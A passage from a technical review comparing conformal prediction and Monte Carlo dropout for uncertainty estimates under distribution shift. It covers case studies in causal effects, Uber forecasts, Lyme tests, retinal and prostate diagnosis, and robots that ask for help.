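Estimating the effect of a treatment inherently creates a distribution shift. Hospital records contain the doses that doctors chose for each kind of patient, so if a doctor wants to predict the effect of a different dose, that combination of patient and dose may be rare in the records. Ordinary split conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee under this shift.

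*Conformal prediction for causal effects of continuous treatments* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2024) adapts the conformal threshold to the change of dose. The method uses the propensity, the probability density of each dose for a given patient under the old prescribing habits. If the propensity is unknown, the method estimates it, and the user has to supply a limit on the estimation error. The guarantee also assumes that the records include every characteristic that affects both the dose and the outcome.

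They compared these conformal intervals with raw dropout intervals from the same network, which had a dropout rate of 0.1. The data were artificial, so they could calculate the outcome of any treatment. In four tests that set the treatment to a specific value, at a nominal level of 95%, the dropout intervals contained the true outcome 2% to 28% of the time, while the conformal intervals always contained it. At a nominal level of 80%, coverage was 2% to 11% for dropout and 83% to 88% for the conformal method.

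Leaving out measurement noise is unlikely to explain dropout's low coverage here, because Schröder and colleagues describe the noise in their data as low. The dropout passes must have given similar predictions that were wrong for the new treatments. Deep ensembles also had very low coverage.

The comparison favours the conformal method because it received information about the shift and dropout did not. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary conformal prediction would have done as well. Coverage of 100% at a nominal level of 95% also suggests that some intervals were wider than necessary, and the researchers say their intervals are conservative when the treatment is set to one specific value.

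They also applied both methods to 14,719 intensive-care patients, predicting blood pressure after different durations of mechanical ventilation. The conformal intervals widened for long durations, which few patients in the training data had received, and the dropout intervals were narrower. Nobody can measure coverage here, because each patient received only one duration. The dropout intervals may well have been overconfident, but their width alone does not prove it.

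### When calibration lowers coverage on unfamiliar data

In the soil study, calibration raised dropout's coverage of clay-rich soils from 11% to 26%, but calibration can also lower coverage. Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction*, explain that the effect depends on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident on the calibration data.

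These experiments compare conformal sets with credible sets, which contain the most probable labels until their total probability reaches the nominal level. If a network's 90% credible sets cover only 80% of the calibration cases, the network is overconfident, and conformal prediction raises the threshold, which enlarges the sets for familiar and unfamiliar images alike. If the credible sets cover 97%, the network is underconfident, and conformal prediction lowers the threshold. This also shrinks the sets for unfamiliar images, which may have needed the extra labels.

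Suppose a network gives an unfamiliar scan probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 for four diagnoses, and the third is correct. The 90% credible set contains the first three labels, which total 0.95, so it includes the correct one. If the network was underconfident on the calibration scans, the conformal threshold might be 0.75. The conformal set would then contain only the first two labels, which total 0.80, and leave out the correct one. If the network was overconfident on those scans, the threshold might be 0.97, and the conformal set would contain all four labels.

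When both kinds of set add labels in the same order, one always contains the other, so it is certain whether conformal prediction raises or lowers coverage for a given network and threshold. The size of the effect depends on how the network's probabilities change on unfamiliar images. Scemama and Kapusta tested this on image classification with ordinary training, deep ensembles and three approximate Bayesian methods. The effect differed considerably between these five methods, which did not include Monte Carlo dropout.

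However, the same reasoning should apply to dropout classifiers. In tests by Kompa and colleagues, the coverage of dropout prediction sets was above the nominal level on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but below it on corrupted ones. Conformal calibration on the unaltered images would have made the sets smaller and probably lowered their coverage of the corrupted images further. Dropout regression intervals are more often too narrow on familiar data, so calibration usually widens them, which can only help coverage on other data, as it did with the soils.

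Users of an underconfident classifier can avoid the loss by using the higher of two thresholds, the conformal one and the nominal level. The conformal guarantee for exchangeable data still holds, because raising the threshold never removes labels from a set. However, the sets for familiar images become larger, and coverage on unfamiliar images still has no guarantee.

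## Evidence from clinics, forecasting services and robots

Most evidence from practical applications comes from stored records, even for systems that were in live use. Conformal prediction usually reached its nominal coverage on records like those used for calibration, but often fell far short on records from elsewhere. Dropout intervals at Uber reached nominal coverage only after the researchers added two other sources of variance.

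| System | Method | How researchers tested it | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber trip forecasts | Dropout | Stored data (the method also ran live for alerts) | Coverage |
| Lyme disease test | Dropout | Stored blood serum | Sensitivity |
| Detection of retinal disease | Dropout | Stored images | Accuracy after referral |
| Detection of prostate cancer | Conformal | Stored slides | Coverage and errors |
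| Table and kitchen robots | Conformal | Laboratory trials with real robots | Success rate |
| Sepsis alerts | Conformal | Live use in two emergency departments | Quality of care and survival |

### Trip forecasts at Uber

The ride-hailing company Uber monitors millions of metrics and sends an alert when a value falls outside its 95% prediction interval. Intervals that are too narrow therefore cause false alarms. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, built such intervals from Monte Carlo dropout. In their trip forecasts, an encoder condenses a city's last 28 days of trips into a short list of numbers. A second network, the prediction network, uses this list and information about holidays to forecast the next day. The intervals allow for three sources of uncertainty:

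- Model uncertainty is the variance of the forecast over a few hundred passes with dropout in the prediction network.
- Model misspecification is their term for uncertainty about inputs unlike the training data. To include it, they apply dropout in the encoder too. An unusual month should get an unusual encoding, and random changes to the encoding then spread to the forecast.
- Noise is the mean squared error of the forecasts on validation months kept out of training.

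The dropout passes through both networks give one variance, η₁², for the first two sources. The noise variance is η₂². The interval is then

forecast ± 1.96 · √(η₁² + η₂²)

If the dropout passes have a standard deviation of 3% and the validation errors have one of 4%, the combined standard deviation is 5% and the interval extends 9.8% on either side of the prediction. The noise term here comes from measured errors, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's depends on a prior that the user has to choose.

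Zhu and Laptev measured coverage on stored daily trip counts from eight large cities in the United States and Canada. They trained on three years of data, validated on the next four months and tested on the last eight months.

| Included in the 95% interval | Average of eight cities | Chicago | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the prediction network | 78.2% | 71.9% | 85.9% |
| Dropout in both networks | 90.6% | 80.2% | 95.8% |
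| Dropout in both networks, plus noise | 95.2% | 90.5% | 99.2% |

Average coverage for the full intervals is almost exactly on target, but the Chicago intervals missed 9.5% of days, nearly twice the permitted share. With roughly 250 test days per city, chance alone would rarely move coverage by more than three percentage points, unless the misses cluster on neighbouring days.

The close match in the average may also be partly luck. The validation errors already include the network's own mistakes, so adding the dropout variance counts some of the uncertainty twice. Zhu and Laptev acknowledge that their noise estimate tends to be too high. If the errors had been normally distributed and as large in the test months as in the validation months, the noise term alone would have given about 95% coverage, and the full intervals more. Coverage of 95.2% suggests that the errors were larger in the test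 months and that the extra variance happened to offset the increase.

In live use, the uncertainty calculation took less than ten milliseconds per metric. On a sample of 100 hand-labelled metrics, the method caught all 17 true anomalies and raised four false alarms. Zhu and Laptev reported coverage only for the stored trip data. Coverage on the live metrics would be hard to interpret, because a value outside the interval may indicate either a bad forecast or a real outage.

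### Discarding uncertain Lyme disease tests

A clinic can also use dropout to decide which results to discard, without computing intervals. Goncharov, Ghosh and colleagues tried this in *Autonomous Uncertainty Quantification for Computational Point-of-care Sensors* (2025), using a paper test for Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. The test takes less than 20 minutes. A smartphone photographs 25 spots on the paper that react to antibodies in the patient's blood serum, and a small network converts their colours into a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as positive.

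The researchers ran the network once without dropout and 1,000 times with it. They then calculated

F = 1 / |score without dropout − average score with dropout|

and discarded every result with F below 8.5, which means that the two scores differed by more than about 0.12. If the ordinary score is 0.35 and the dropout average is 0.50, F is 6.7 and the clinic discards the result.

This rule ignores the spread of the dropout scores. If half the passes gave 0.1, half gave 0.9 and the ordinary score was 0.5, the difference would be zero and the result would count as reliable. The network was also trained with a dropout rate of 50%, while the test used 10%. The Bayesian derivation assumes the same rate for both, so F is better regarded as a warning sign that needs to be validated on data.

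The blind test used 87 paper tests on stored serum from 29 patients. Without the rule, sensitivity (the share of infected samples that test positive) was 88.2%. The rule discarded nine results, including four of the six false negatives, and sensitivity among the remaining results was 95.7%.

The counts imply that 51 of the 87 tests used serum from infected patients. The rule discarded one correct positive result, so the number of correct positives fell from 45 to 44. Sensitivity rose because the calculation excluded the discarded results. Patients would benefit because a clinic would repeat four tests that gave false negatives, but it would also have to repeat one correct positive and four correct negatives.

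Each patient had three tests, so only about 17 patients were infected, and the six false negatives could have come from as few as two people. Goncharov and colleagues chose the cut-off of 8.5 on the same 93 tests they used to train the network. They recommend collecting more samples from several biobanks and regions. They didn't measure coverage, because the method doesn't produce prediction sets.

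### Referring uncertain retinal images

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested a similar use of dropout on far more data. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They used networks to classify stored images by whether they showed a sight-threatening form of the disease. They then ranked the images by uncertainty, assumed that an expert would examine the most uncertain ones, and measured the networks' performance on the rest.

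In one experiment, the networks trained on eyes with at most moderate disease and then classified 3,524 images of more severe disease. The dropout network classified all the remaining images correctly once about half had gone to an expert, whereas a network without dropout had to refer nearly 70%. The shift from moderate to severe disease was probably relatively easy because many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the moderate ones.

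In the other experiment, networks trained on American images classified 2,929 images taken in India with different equipment. The table gives the dropout network's results. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Images referred | US accuracy | US AUC | India accuracy | India AUC |
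|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 91.4% | 86.8% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 95.3% | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| 70% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 88.2% | 65.3% |

Referring half of the American images reduced the error rate on the rest from 9.1% to 2.6%. Referring half of the Indian images reduced it only from 13.2% to 11.9%, so an expert would have examined those images for little benefit.

The AUC on the Indian images fell steeply even though accuracy rose slightly. This could happen if most of the retained images had scores near 0 and about an eighth of them showed diseased eyes. Accuracy would still be about 88%, but the scores would hardly separate diseased eyes from healthy ones. Missing disease in this way is especially dangerous because the network is highly confident and no expert sees the image.

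Without referral, the AUC was higher on the Indian images than on the American ones. Band and colleagues warn that a clinic checking only this figure could wrongly conclude that the system was ready for use.

Performance on familiar data also didn't predict which method would do best in India. An approximation that uses an independent normal distribution for each weight was less accurate than dropout on the American images. But on the Indian images, referring half of them raised its accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1%.

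### Prediction sets for prostate biopsies

Conformal prediction can also be used to choose cases for referral. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applied it to stored slides of prostate biopsies, most of them from a screening trial in Stockholm. The study used 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men for training and calibration and 3,059 from 676 men for testing. Mondrian calibration set separate thresholds for "benign" and "cancer". If a prediction set contained both labels, the system flagged the biopsy for a pathologist.

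The table shows the results at a nominal level of 99.9%.

| Test biopsies | Errors without prediction sets | Errors with prediction sets | Flagged for a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory and scanners (794) | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| Rare tissue types (179) | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

Prediction sets prevented most errors by referring difficult cases to people, but on rare tissue this meant referring most cases. The system did not give the single label "benign" to any of the collection's 108 benign samples that look like cancer. Its single labels were wrong in 3 of 36 cases on rare tissue, compared with 1 of 619 on ordinary biopsies.

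Olsson and colleagues had too few calibration cases to guarantee 99.9% coverage. A finite threshold at that level requires at least 999 cases per class, and they had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. With that many cases, a finite threshold can guarantee at most about 99.8% coverage for benign biopsies and 99.7% for those with cancer. The usual correction for the new case would have put both labels in every set, but the rule they describe leaves it out. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that guarantees for a single calibration, as in most clinics, are informative only when the calibration set is very large.

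Olsson and colleagues also predicted the grade of each cancer on a five-step scale. Without conformal prediction, the network's grade differed from the reference pathologist's for 33% of the cancers. At a nominal level of 80%, the prediction sets had 80.5% coverage, but 43% of them contained several grades. In a separate collection of 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the sets contained 83% of the specialists' individual grades.

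Coverage failed when the scanner changed. The researchers scanned 449 slides on two different machines, so that only the scanner varied and not the tissue. A model trained on images from one machine exceeded the permitted error rate at every nominal level when tested on images from the other. Calibration also failed on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory and 1,220 from a Norwegian hospital, both of which used other scanners.

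A statistical test could detect these changes with 49 slides for the new scanner and 10 and 12 for the two outside laboratories. A hospital could run such a test before it starts using a system, but repeating it would require one of the monitoring methods that limit false alarms over time. Olsson and colleagues list as a limitation the lack of a prospective study, which would follow new patients as they arrive.

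### Records from other hospitals and years

Three studies from 2026 measured how much coverage fell from a nominal 90% on stored records from a different source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a skin-lesion classifier on images from another device. *The dashboard says "perfect"* calibrated network-attack detectors on one year's data and tested them on another year's.

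| Task | Coverage on familiar data | Coverage on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease, another hospital's patients | 80% to 98% | 21% to 25% |
| Skin lesions, another device | 90% | 84% |
| Network attacks, another year | 90% | 15% to 38% |

The kidney and network models were not neural networks, but the conformal guarantee fails in the same way for any model. The kidney result is remarkably bad, because choosing one of the two classes at random would give 50% coverage. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026), four conformal methods for classifying pancreatic cancers had 78% to 85% coverage on another group of patients, below the nominal 95%. Correcting for covariate shift did not bring coverage up to 95%.

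Set sizes sometimes served as a warning. The share of skin images with a single label fell from 51% to 26%. On the network data, the share of sets that did not contain exactly one label rose to between 42% and 85%, which a user could see without knowing the true labels. But set sizes did not show whether the remaining single labels were reliable. For one kind of model, those labels were right 98% of the time when the data moved from 2017 to 2018, but only 42% of the time when it moved from 2018 to 2017.

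Good coverage can also come with uninformative prediction sets. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), coverage was close to the nominal 90%, but 72.7% of the sets contained both possible outcomes. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels several experts gave the same cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often also included unlikely ones.

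### Robots that ask before acting

A household robot can respond to a large prediction set by asking a person what to do. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robots That Ask For Help* with KnowNo, a system that uses a language model to plan a robot's actions. Suppose a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model lists possible actions and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction removes the improbable ones. The robot carries out the action that remains, or asks the person to choose if there are several.

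The researchers calibrated on 400 examples and allowed for the chance that these were unusually easy. For a target of 75%, this means calibrating at about 80%, so that 99% of possible calibration sets give at least 75% coverage.

In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one example. They set its nonconformity score to 1 minus the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step. If the probabilities for a three-step task are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

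The laboratory trials used real robots. One arm sorted toy food on a table, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

| | Table robot | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Trials in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |
| Correct plans without any help | 41% | 62% |

Both robots met their targets for the rate of correct plans, which corresponds to coverage. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because a robot can choose the right action and still fail to carry it out. The guarantee assumes that the planned actions succeed and that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly. The table robot's figures come from 50 trials, so chance alone gives them a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

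The table robot needed help in nearly every trial, but in only 58% of individual steps. A simpler method that added up the model's uncalibrated probabilities produced correct plans at the same rate, but asked for help in every trial with the table robot and in 81% of trials with the kitchen robot. When the researchers replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, without running the physical robot, plans were still correct 87% of the time. The system asked for help in 86% of cases, so the weaker model led to more questions instead of more errors. *LBAP* (2024) describes KnowNo as a basic baseline and also considers whether each action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to its success.

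The guarantee also requires that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks and that people answer correctly. Ren and colleagues drew both sets of tasks from the same distribution and assumed faithful answers. They suggest that a robot could collect calibration examples in its user's home but did not test this.

### Coverage in live use

Published coverage figures from live systems are hard to find. A short search on live systems in general and on hospitals found none from 2025 or 2026, but it did not include driving, weather or language-model products by name.

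Conformal prediction is nevertheless in live use in COMPOSER, a neural network that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning*, a review, describes it as designed to reduce false alarms by detecting unfamiliar patients. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced it. They aimed to measure its effect on patients rather than its coverage, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

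Outside neural networks, The Washington Post's *elex-live-model* uses conformal prediction to estimate uncounted votes on election nights. The first results often come from small communities with more in-person voting, so they rarely represent the votes still to come (Stanford News, 2021). However, the newspaper can compare its intervals with the final count soon afterwards.

Some recent studies come closer to live use but still fall short of it. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* (2026) processed 4,900 stored chest X-rays in batches of ten and revealed the true labels after each batch, but the researchers had shuffled the images, which removes any gradual change over time. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) presents a monitoring service for AI products but measures coverage on artificial data and benchmark answers.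 *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting* (2026) reports coverage near the nominal level on a controlled test set and warns that this does not guarantee the same coverage when clinical data drift.

Live figures are probably lacking because true labels often arrive late or only for selected cases. A household robot, for instance, learns the right answer when it asks for help but may never learn it when it acts alone. Treatment can also change the predicted outcome. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient recovers, it may be impossible to know whether the alert was right. Theoretical work often avoids this difficulty. For example, *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies how to keep misses below a fixed limit at all times, but assumes that the true answer is known after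 every query.

Missing labels can't explain every gap in the published evidence. Uber learns the true number of trips the next day, and a weather service learns the true temperature just as quickly. Such organisations could easily measure coverage, but they may have no commercial reason to publish it.
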